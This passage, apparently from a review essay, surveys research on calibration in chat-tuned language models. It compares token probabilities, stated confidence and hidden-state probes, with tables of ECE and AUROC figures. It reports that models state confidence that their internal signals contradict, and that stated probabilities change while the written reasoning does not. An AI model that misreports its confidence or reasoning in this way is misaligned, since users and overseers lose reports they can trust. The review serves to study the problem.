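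Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested imitation on its own in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*. They trained three base models separately on each of two public collections of example answers, then tested them on a version of MMLU in 42 languages. The ECE of Gemma 2 2B rose from 0.051 to 0.317 with one collection and to 0.185 with the other. Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.023 to about 0.07 with both, and Mistral 7B went from 0.041 to 0.053 and 0.066. In Yoruba, which was absent from the examples, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. The models had apparently learned to be more confident in general, in addition to whatever they learned about particular questions.

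Imitation training is therefore enough to worsen calibration, though often only modestly. In the same experiment, however, it improved Mistral 7B's poor calibration on a multilingual version of MMLU-Pro, lowering its ECE from 0.150 to about 0.13.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, offer a theoretical reason for the loss of calibration. They borrow a theorem that puts an upper limit on a model's calibration error when it faces questions unlike its training examples. The limit is tighter when the network's features are less dependent on one another. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning makes these features less diverse, which loosens the limit. A looser limit permits worse calibration but doesn't show that the reduced diversity caused it.

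After imitation, developers usually train the network on preferences or rewards, and here the objective itself stops favouring calibration. Suppose a right answer earns one point. Among questions that the network can't tell apart, Glasgow is right 70% of the time and York 20%. If the network writes "Glasgow" with probability q and "York" otherwise, its average reward is

0.7q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.5q

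The expected reward is highest when the model gives Glasgow a probability q of 1, whereas cross-entropy is lowest at 0.7. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty keeps q below 1, but the reward still raises it above 0.7.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version trained by imitation, and a version trained by imitation and then by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the rejected one. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. One would expect this pattern from their theory of calibration, which applies only to training with losses like cross-entropy. The comparison is valuable because the three versions share one lineage, but it covers only one model family and one preference method.

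A third proposal concerns the reward model, a separate network that scores answers during training in place of human judges. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) reports that reward models often give higher scores to answers that express high confidence, whether or not the answers are right. A chat model trained on such scores will learn to sound sure. This is a natural explanation for high stated confidence, but it explains less about the probability the model assigns to a bare letter answer such as "B", which contains no confident wording to reward.

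Xiao and colleagues (2025) blame what they call preference collapse. As Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise it, optimising for human preference leads the model to neglect alternative answers that might be correct and concentrate its probability on one. The jump in confidence on GPQA and the tendency of chat models to repeat themselves across many samples both fit this account. But preference collapse partly describes the result rather than explaining it. The reward calculation above gives one reason it would happen, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart by looking at finished models.

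Chat training also changes what a token probability measures. Base models that answered quiz questions directly did not behave like the predictor of best guesses in the coin example, but chat models come much closer to it. When a chat model gives "B" a probability of 0.99, that number may be a good forecast of what a decisive assistant will write but a poor estimate of whether B is right.

### Rescaled or lost?

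If post-training only stretches the probabilities towards 0 and 1, a simple correction, usually *temperature scaling*, can undo it. A network computes a raw score for every token, then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number T before exponentiating it.

If two options have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the odds are 19 to 1. A temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root, about 4.4 to 1, so 0.95 becomes about 0.81. Researchers choose the temperature that makes the probabilities best fit a set of graded answers.

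Probabilities that look equally extreme may still contain useful differences. At a temperature of 4, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.76, while 0.9999 becomes 0.91. An ECE calculation that groups everything above 0.9 together treats the two original numbers as practically the same, so a very poor ECE like Gemma 3 4B's doesn't show that the network can no longer separate answers that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely.

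But neither temperature scaling nor any other rescaling can separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score, as with the persona that always said "90%". *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini gave its answer a probability of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Rescaling can still lower the ECE, and a correction somewhat more elaborate than temperature scaling brought GPT-4o's ECE on MMLU to 0.048. Some of the ties may come from rounding in OpenAI's interface rather than from the network, but anyone who relies on the interface loses the information either way.

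According to Hu and colleagues, temperature scaling is also limited because it needs graded answers for each task and never changes which answer the model ranks first.

**Label smoothing** is meant to prevent the stretching during imitation training. Ordinarily the target probability is 1 for the token in the example answer and 0 for every other token. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target for the example's token is about 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over the vocabulary. Pushing that token's probability far above 0.9 then increases the loss.

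In 2025 experiments by Huang and colleagues, smoothing lowered the ECE on English MMLU from 0.096 to 0.028 for Mistral 7B, from 0.050 to 0.012 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.341 to 0.020 for Gemma 2 2B, all with the same collection of examples. Accuracy changed by at most half a point. In their 42-language test, smoothing lowered Gemma 2 2B's ECE from 0.317 to 0.044, slightly below the base model's 0.051. Llama and Mistral also ended close to their base models.

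Smoothing helped less in the smaller Llama 3 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues prove that a large vocabulary and small hidden states limit how far a network can concentrate its probability on one token. Such a network has less overconfidence to correct, and smoothing does nothing for underconfidence. The experiments also stop after imitation training, so they don't test whether the benefit would survive the preference training that follows in most chat products.

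**Merging** sets each weight in the network to a value between the base model's and the chat model's, with no further training. Hu and colleagues varied the chat model's share from 0 to 1. Here are the results for four of their settings on Gemma 3 12B. The instruction-following score is the percentage of checkable instructions, such as a minimum word count, that the model followed. The safety score comes from a test for toxic text.

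| Share of chat model | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro | ECE, MMLU-Pro | Instruction following | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (chat) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

An equal mixture of the base and post-trained models removes about half of the calibration error and is more accurate than either model alone, but it loses much of what post-training added. Raising the post-trained model's share to 0.9 keeps nearly all of the instruction following and still removes a fifth of the calibration error, but the safety score drops by 28 points. Hu and colleagues argue that no mixture is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download, but this does little to reassure a company that wants to use a mixture in a product.

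We also can't use merging to determine whether the chat model had lost information, because half of the mixture's weights come from a network that never went through post-training. Label smoothing has a similar limitation, since it shows that a different training run would have produced a better-calibrated model but doesn't recover anything from the poorly calibrated one.

### Ranking before and after post-training

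A better test is to compare the AUROC of the base and chat versions, because stretching alone would not change it. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Llama 2 7B in *Mapping from Meaning*. They sampled twelve answers to each of 1,000 questions and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They used that spread to predict whether the model was right, treating less spread as higher confidence.

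The AUROC fell from 0.875 for the base model to 0.792 for the chat model on TriviaQA, and from 0.778 to 0.681 on Natural Questions, a second set of factual questions. By this measure, post-training made the model's answers less informative about which questions it was getting wrong, which stretching the confidence scale alone would not do.

Some of that information was still in the network, though. When Cox and colleagues sampled two answers to each of six wordings of a question, the chat model's AUROC rose to 0.836 on TriviaQA and 0.731 on Natural Questions. The base model's AUROC barely changed, so the gap between the two shrank by about half on both tests. The chat model's answers also varied more with the wording than the base model's did. It may consistently answer York to one wording and Glasgow to another, which sampling twelve answers to a single wording would not reveal.

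The remaining gap is harder to interpret, partly because twelve samples are a coarse measure. If a chat model answers one question with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.9999, it will usually repeat each answer all twelve times, and the two questions will tie. Cox and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes probable answers even more probable. The model's token probabilities might therefore rank its answers better than the samples do. The two versions also get different questions right, so they don't face quite the same ranking task. Finally, Llama 2 7B is a small model from 2023, with much lighter post-training than current chat models.

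## Stated confidence compared with token probabilities

Chat training often makes a model's token probabilities overconfident, so it might be better to ask the persona how sure it is. Many researchers instead assume that the probabilities are the better measure. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), for example, argues that probabilities have a "theoretical advantage" because they come directly from the model's learned distribution, while a report of confidence also depends on how well the model can describe its own uncertainty. Two papers from 2023 give conflicting evidence on this question.

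### Two opposed results

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared two ways of testing what a model has learned about English. In the direct test, they measured the probabilities the model gave to two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and the model passed if the grammatical one was more probable. In the question test, they put both sentences into a prompt, asked which was better English, and compared the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the reply. They ran similar pairs of tests on single sentences, on predicting the last word of a sentence, and on choosing the more plausible of two endings, such as whether an archer releases an arrow or an interview.

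Hu and Levy tested three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. Measuring a model's probabilities directly nearly always gave better results than asking it a question. The two methods also agreed less as the question became less like plain next-word prediction. They conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't prove that a model has failed to learn the rule.

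Grammar is a favourable test for token probabilities, though. Most sentences in the training text are grammatical, so a network that predicts this text well has to give "Every child has studied" a higher probability than an ungrammatical version of it. But when most writers are wrong, as on the health forum, predicting the text well doesn't require giving the true answer a higher probability. Hu and Levy also had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4, because OpenAI did not provide their token probabilities.

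Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) studied these chat products, along with Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They used factual questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. In the simplest version, they asked the persona for its best guess and the probability that it was correct. In another, they asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and kept the most probable one. To estimate the model's own probability, they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer.

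These are the expected calibration errors (ECE), averaged over the three sets of questions:

| Model | Share of ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (ChatGPT) | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4 | 0.247 | 0.192 | 0.098 |
| Claude 1 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.199 |
| Claude 2 | 0.226 | 0.207 | 0.131 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.274 | 0.218 | 0.135 |

The paper is known for finding that stated confidence often cuts the ECE by about half. On these averages, the reduction is that large only when the persona lists four guesses, and even then not for Claude 1. With one guess, the improvement is modest. Tian and colleagues compare the benefit of extra guesses to the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives.

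Bad scaling of the sample shares can't explain the whole difference. When the researchers applied temperature scaling to both scores, the persona's stated one-guess confidence had the lower ECE for every model on every set of questions. The Brier score, which also rewards telling right answers from wrong ones, gave mixed results. After rescaling, the sample shares had the better Brier score for four of the five models on TriviaQA, while stated confidence did better for all five on TruthfulQA.

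The paper is weaker evidence about token probabilities than its reputation suggests. The share of ten samples that give an answer is a coarse estimate of that answer's probability, although doubling the number of samples for GPT-3.5 Turbo made no meaningful difference. The methods also didn't always rate the same answer. For example, the most common answer in ten samples might be Glasgow while the persona's single guess is York. The two scores would then describe different claims, one true and one false.

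### What later studies found

On grammar, the advantage of measuring probabilities directly over asking the model shrinks as models grow. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) suggests that a question adds work unrelated to grammar, because the model has to interpret the question, compare two sentences and express its choice as a number. Psychologists make the same point about young children, who may fail a test because they don't understand the instructions.

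If so, the extra work should lower weaker models' scores more. Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap between the direct test and the question test generally narrowed with size, both for grammar and for predicting the last word of a passage. For grammar, though, it stayed fairly flat in two of the five model families. The gap also narrowed during the training of OLMo 7B, an open model whose intermediate versions researchers can download. Its direct word prediction levelled off early, while its answers to questions kept improving.

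*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) extended the comparison to 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters, including chat models. On grammar, the direct test was more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, while the question test was more accurate for those with 70 billion or more. Hu and Levy's result therefore doesn't hold for large models, at least on grammar.

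Song and colleagues tested whether large models have become better at reporting their own probabilities. If a model's answers are based on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. A fair test requires the other model to be very similar, because similar models agree on most sentences anyway. The researchers therefore included versions of OLMo-2 that differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

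A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. Even within one model, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25. Agreement between the choices was also low, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also found no sign of self-access in word prediction or when they looked only at the largest models.

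This is a null result, and some other model or task might still show self-access. But it suggests that something other than reading out their sentence probabilities made the large models more accurate. They might draw on the grammar books and arguments about usage in their training text. A model's answer to a question about a sentence is then a separate source of information about grammar, and sometimes a better one than the sentence's probability.

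On factual questions, the later evidence is mixed. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt just asks for a percentage. A score based on how widely the model spreads its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the stated percentages did. Much of the evidence in favour of probabilities comes from small models like these.

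The quality of stated confidence varies greatly among leading models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to evaluate the stated confidence of 15 models. Someone who picked one of four options at random and always said "25%" would score 0.1875. Several models did worse than this despite reasonable accuracy, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. The test uses only the models' text, so it can't show whether their token probabilities would have done better.

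Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude from the wider literature that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. They also point out that users rely on stated confidence, so its errors matter even when a better score exists inside the model.

### One answer in two prompts

Some of this disagreement comes from how researchers measure token probability. Kim and Kang showed how much by changing only the text before each answer, while keeping the stated confidence and the verdict on the answer fixed. They tested five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and part of MMLU), for a total of 20 combinations.

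The earlier question about the UK's first European City of Culture illustrates their method. The prompt, which comes from Tian and colleagues, asks for only a best guess and the probability that it is correct, on separate lines that start with "Guess:" and "Probability:". Suppose the model answers York, which is wrong, and gives a probability of 0.85. The guess, its stated probability, and the fact that it is wrong stay the same in what follows.

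The researchers find the token probability of York by inserting it into a text and reading off the probability of its tokens. In the *bare context*, the user's message contains only the question, with the labels "Question:" and "Answer:", and the assistant's reply starts with York. Many chat models would start such a reply with a full sentence, so some of the probability goes to "The" as well as to cities such as York and Glasgow. In the *guess context*, the user's message is the original prompt, and the assistant's reply starts with "Guess:" followed by York. The prompt's instructions rule out full sentences, so the probability goes mainly to York and other cities.

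Suppose York gets the average score in each context, 0.149 and 0.732. Since York is wrong, the ideal score is 0. The bare context is off by 0.15, the guess context by 0.73 and the stated confidence by 0.85. If the model had written Glasgow, the correct answer, with the same three scores, the ideal score would have been 1 and the errors would have been 0.85, 0.27 and 0.15. The bare context looks best on a wrong answer and worst on a right one only because its scores are low.

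The full results show the same effect. The guess context gave the better-calibrated token probability in eight of the ten combinations where the model was right more than half the time, and in none of those where the model was right less than half the time.

| Reading, average over 20 combinations | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability, bare context | 0.309 | 0.568 |
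| Token probability, guess context | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The two contexts have almost the same average ECE, but the token probability was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations in the bare context and too high in all 20 in the guess context. Within a combination, changing the context moved the difference in ECE between stated confidence and token probability by 0.287 on average. That difference averaged 0.304 in the bare context. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the change reversed which of the two measures was better calibrated, by more than chance variation would explain.

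The AUROC figures better show which reading carries more information, because rescaling can't change them. The persona's stated confidence ranks answers better than the token probability does in the bare context, but worse in the guess context. The guess context improved the token probability's ranking in all 20 combinations, and in 8 of them it clearly reversed which reading ranked answers better.

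Most of the improvement came from the instructions. Kim and Kang started from the question alone and added parts of the original prompt one at a time. An instruction to give only a short guess raised the token probability's AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722, even though the instruction didn't mention confidence. When they later added the request for a probability, it had almost no effect on ranking if the reply began with "Guess:".

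A likely explanation is that the instruction fixes the answer's wording, which otherwise adds noise to the probability of a free-text answer. The multiple-choice results support this. The answer there is a single letter, so wording hardly matters, and the change of context moved the ECE comparison by less than 0.06 in four of the five models. Qwen3.5-9B was the exception, with unexplained changes of 0.15 and 0.34 on the two tests.

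Small model size doesn't explain the effect, which was at least as large in four bigger chat models, including one with 72 billion parameters. The effect was about half as large in base models, where the guess context improved ranking in only 9 of 20 combinations. But the base models often ignored the requested layout, and for two of them less than a sixth of the answers were usable.

Stated confidence also depended on how an answer was worded. In a further test, Kim and Kang wrote an answer after "Guess:" themselves and let the model supply only the probability. On TriviaQA, replacing another model's wrong answer with the standard form of the right answer raised the stated confidence by 0.074. Replacing another accepted form of the right answer with the standard form raised it by 0.114, so the choice between two correct forms affected the persona's confidence more than the difference between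 right and wrong did. Across all the questions, the persona gave the right answer a lower confidence than the other model's wrong answer in 22% of pairs, and the same confidence in 46%.

Kim and Kang tested only short answers from open models that did not reason before replying.

### When the description is right and the probabilities are wrong

Nobody can say what probability a model should give an answer such as York to a factual question. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this problem in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* by telling the model what its probabilities should be. They asked GPT-4o to produce one outcome, with a 70% probability of A and a 30% probability of B. A model that followed the instruction would give the token "A" a probability of 0.7.

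When told to write A with 70% probability and B with 30%, GPT-4o wrote A in all 200 separate requests. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it wrote B every time. It evidently used the instruction only to pick the more likely option. The token probability of "A" was about 2.5 million times that of "B" with the 70/30 instruction in the prompt, and about 665 times without it.

Jang and colleagues measure such errors with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A model that always writes A when the target is 70/30 has a distance of (|1 − 0.7| + |0 − 0.3|) / 2 = 0.3.

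Over five tasks of this kind, the average distance was 0.52 when GPT-4o produced one outcome at a time. Changes to the prompt, such as adding examples or telling the model about its bias, left it between 0.43 and 0.52. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution instead, as a list of 20 outcomes or a set of probabilities, the distance fell to 0.03.

Part of that success is trivial because the prompt already contained the distribution, so writing down the probabilities was close to copying. The list of 20 also wasn't a set of random draws. GPT-4o wrote the outcomes in nearly the same order every time, and for a fair coin it tended to alternate heads and tails. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of one item, the original failure returned. These tasks are good evidence that token probabilities can be badly wrong, but they only weakly support the claim that the model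 has knowledge missing from those probabilities.

Chat training made the failure worse at every stage in OLMo-2 7B, whose developers have released the model at each step:

| OLMo-2 7B | Mean distance from the target |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After imitation of example answers | 0.321 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 0.442 |

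The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B all did badly on the two hardest tasks, but average distances rose from about 0.2 in the base versions to between 0.34 and 0.54 in the chat versions. Additional training alone isn't enough to cause this increase. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, mostly computer code, but without chat training, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

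The prompts for the base models included three solved examples and those for the chat models included none. This could have distorted the comparison, so Jang and colleagues also gave base and trained versions the same prompt. The distance still rose from 0.236 to 0.317 in OLMo-2 after imitation training, and from 0.198 in base Qwen2.5 to 0.459 in its chat version.

Closed models show the same contrast. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and two open models described the distributions almost perfectly, with a distance of at most 0.05 on every task. When they produced one outcome at a time, the distance exceeded 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average distance when producing outcomes this way, about 0.29, compared with 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

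A more demanding test used 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. This time the prompt did not contain the right distribution. Some social scientists use chat models to simulate survey respondents, so Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real results. When they instead asked GPT-4o once how the population would answer, without simulating respondents, the distance was 0.22.

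Many people who share the same six characteristics disagree with one another, and the model's answers should reflect that. A lack of variation isn't always an error, though, because a real person would also give much the same answer if asked repeatedly. In a smaller test with 50 requests for each pair of simulated person and question, 57% of the pairs produced the same answer every time. The distance was 0.48 when the simulated people matched those who had actually answered each question, so the choice of simulated people doesn't explain the poor result either.

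GPT-4o may have seen Pew's published results in training, which would have given the description an unfair advantage. But even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, the description was closer than the simulated answers, by 0.34 to 0.49. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the full set of questions. Still, a distance of 0.22 is far from perfect, and a description of a population that nobody has surveyed can't be checked.

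Jang and colleagues recovered some of the missing variation by changing the order of the options and the phrasing of the question between requests, which reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. In two open models, this also brought the pooled answers closer to the distribution each model described. Similarly, Cox and colleagues found that using several wordings of a question with Llama 2 recovered information about which answers were wrong.

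For chat models, these results support Wagner and Abend's advice to ask for a probability rather than take it from the token probabilities. Training that rewards the best single reply pushes the probability of the token "A" towards 1, but it doesn't push the number in a reply such as "A has a 70% chance" towards 100, because the best reply there contains 70.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

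A comparison of stated confidence and token probability should use the same answer and the same judgment of its correctness for both. The grading rule also affects the result. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer instead of accepting close variants, the comparison of expected calibration error (ECE) moved by 0.181 in the bare context but only 0.005 in the guess context. The stricter rule lowered measured accuracy, bringing it closer to the low token probabilities in the bare context.

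No prompt is neutral for reading a token probability, so the choice of prompt depends on how the probability will be used. If a product uses it to decide whether to show an answer, it makes sense to read it in the prompt that produced the answer. Kim and Kang tested this on a second set of answers, from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence. The token probability ranked those answers best when it was read in a prompt with the same instructions (AUROC 0.775, against 0.573 in the bare context). A developer who sets a threshold in one prompt can't assume that it will work in another.

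Published comparisons use different methods. Kim and Kang examined 15 methods from 12 studies and found that 11 specified the prompt used to obtain the probability. Six of these used a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and five used one that did. Only seven of the 15 specified how to combine the probabilities of several tokens. Because of these differences, two studies can reach opposite conclusions about the same model even if both calculate correctly.

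A comparison also needs a measure of ranking alongside ECE, and it should allow the same rescaling for stated confidence and token probabilities. The prompt that asks the persona for its confidence should be reasonable too, because the choice of model and prompt can determine the result. Asking a small chat model for a bare percentage is a very different test from asking GPT-4 for four guesses with probabilities.

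Even a careful comparison won't show that token probabilities are generally a better guide than stated confidence in chat models. Both are outputs of the same network, chat training changes both, and neither is inherently closer to the truth. For short factual questions put to small open models, token probabilities seem to rank answers by likely correctness better than stated confidence does, if the researcher measures them with the right prompt. Asking the model works better for judging grammar with large models and for estimating the spread of opinion in a population.

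## Internal signs of a wrong answer that the stated confidence leaves out

A model's hidden states might contain a better estimate of whether an answer is right than its stated confidence or token probabilities give. Sarfati and colleagues think so and describe overconfidence as "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". If they are right, a chat model's persona could report its own limits much more reliably without the network learning any new facts.

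### A probe on a forecasting model

The forecasting model studied, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B with extra reward-based training in predicting news events. It reads a question and usually a few news articles, reasons in writing, and then gives an answer and a probability. Its prompt includes a warning that a Brier score will decide its reward. The model was still right only about 37% of the time, while its stated confidence averaged about 50%.

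To build the probe, Sarfati and colleagues left the network unchanged, had it answer each training question once, and used another language model to grade the answers. The prompt and the reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, so the probe must summarise thousands of hidden states. At each token, it reduces the hidden state to two lists of 64 weighted sums each. It multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, then averages each of the 4,096 products over all the tokens. It then takes a weighted sum of these averages and converts it to a number between 0 and 1, which is the estimated chance that the answer is right. The products let the probe detect signals that rise and fall together, which a plain average of the hidden states would hide.

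The researchers tried probes at all 36 layers and seven stopping points in the text, and chose layer 21 at the end of the reasoning. They seem to have based this choice on results from the test questions, which would make the probe look slightly better than it is. They also built simpler probes for two general-purpose open-weight models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

| Model | ECE, probe | ECE, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
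| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

For the forecasting model, the probe's only advantage over the stated confidence is its scale. Anyone with a record of past forecasts could correct the stated confidence by learning to read "93%" as 70%.

The GLM models are better evidence that the persona leaves something out, because the probe also ranks their answers better than the stated confidence does. But their reasoning often contains a draft answer or a probability before the point where the probe stops reading. When Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and the smaller lead could be due to chance.

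The probe's clearest lead was on competition maths, where it had an AUROC of 0.894 on the ordinary Qwen3-8B, against 0.752 for the best score based on token probabilities. On a version of the model trained with rewards for calibrated confidence, the probe still ranked answers better than any measure taken from the model's output (0.929 against 0.865), but the model's stated confidence, once rescaled, had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

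Much of what the probe detects in the forecasting model is present before the reasoning begins. A probe that reads only the prompt has an AUROC of about 0.76. All ten attempts at a question share the same prompt, so this probe gives them the same score. It can estimate how well the model will do on a question, but it can't distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same question.

Reasoning made little difference in a test on a larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters. Sarfati and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning block so that the model had to answer at once. On 67% of the test questions, its immediate answer was the one it gave most often after reasoning. On two sets of questions from a different news source, the figures were 64% and 56%. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, and the confidence the model stated with and without reasoning had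 a rank correlation of 0.90. The model would usually have stated much the same confidence without reasoning, though a user who sees "80%" after a page of careful analysis might take the number as an assessment of that analysis.

The persona's stated probability can also reflect a change in the evidence when its written reasoning does not. In 460 cases, removing one news article from the smaller model's prompt moved its stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those cases, the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between attempts. Across all such tests, including some that added a misleading article, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability 84% of the time.

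### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar offer a geometric explanation for overconfidence. They had Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer each question 50 times and fitted a probe to predict the share of right answers. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information for a good confidence estimate but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

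Perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they may seem that a model represents accuracy and stated confidence separately. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost always nearly perpendicular. Two probes with perpendicular weights can also give correlated scores if the hidden states tend to vary along both directions at once. To check for overlap that a single pair of directions would miss, Miao and Ungar extracted ten directions for each property, and the two sets were nearly as far apart as random ones. But when they instead defined each direction by subtracting the average hidden state in cases where the property was low from the average where it was high, the cosine between the accuracy and stated confidence directions rose to 0.26, so the two properties are probably weakly related.

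The relation also depended on the prompt. When a single prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so hidden states typical of high confidence were also typical of low accuracy. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". The name may be misleading, because the prompt asks for the rating first, and they read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning.

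They then changed the persona's stated confidence by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the confidence direction to the hidden states while the model writes. For each maths problem, the accuracy probe supplied a target, and the researchers chose the multiple that would bring the stated confidence to that target on average. ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral 7B, from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment shows that the direction controls the stated confidence, but not that the model can read its own accuracy signal, because the probe read that signal and the researchers used the result to set the steering.

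Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of the network that push stated confidence up. They took questions that two 3-billion-parameter chat models had answered wrongly with high confidence, and replaced the wrong answer in the prompt with the right one. They then compared how much each part of the network contributed to the confidence rating for each answer, focusing on cases where the persona rated the right answer lower than its own wrong one. A small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, accounted for most of the difference.

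Replacing the output of ten such components with a fixed average cut the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B on a set of factual questions from 0.570 to 0.018. A gentler intervention gave a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146 compared with 0.161 for the first intervention. The better-calibrated setting was therefore worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

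Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that a model's stated confidence mostly expresses how ready the model is to stand by its answer, and is less closely tied to whether the answer is correct.

His experiment borrows from studies in which a rat makes a choice and then either waits for a reward or gives up and starts again. The model first answers a question. In a separate request, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, using one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or a number from 0 to 100. Neither request mentions a later decision. The model then decides, in another request that leaves out the rating, whether to give its answer to a user or abstain. The prompt for this decision warns that some questions have no correct option and that it is better to be safe than sorry.

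Kumaran then asks what the confidence predicts. One AUROC measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Another measures how well it separates answers the model later stands by from those it withholds. The *decision–truth gap* is the difference:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

For example, if confidence has a score of 0.75 for the decision and 0.60 for correctness, the gap is 0.15. Kumaran measured this gap on Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B, without written reasoning, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. He also computed it for the token probability of the chosen option.

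| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Gap, median | Gap, range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence, phrases | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Stated confidence, numbers | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 | −0.05 to +0.25 |
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 | −0.06 to +0.14 |

(The median for numbers leaves out Gemma 4 on one test, where it said "100" more than 98% of the time.)

Stated confidence predicted whether a model would withhold its answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, while the token probability predicted both about equally well. Depending on the model and test, the models withheld wrong answers only 3 to 22 percentage points more often than right ones, and withheld between 6% and 83% of their answers overall.

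The pattern also held with a neutral prompt that left out the warning, and it appeared in four models that reason before answering, including Gemini 3 Flash. With the ten phrases, the gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, with a median of 0.16. But stated confidence was relatively more useful in these models: it ranked right and wrong answers better than the token probability did in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could measure both.

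#### The rival account

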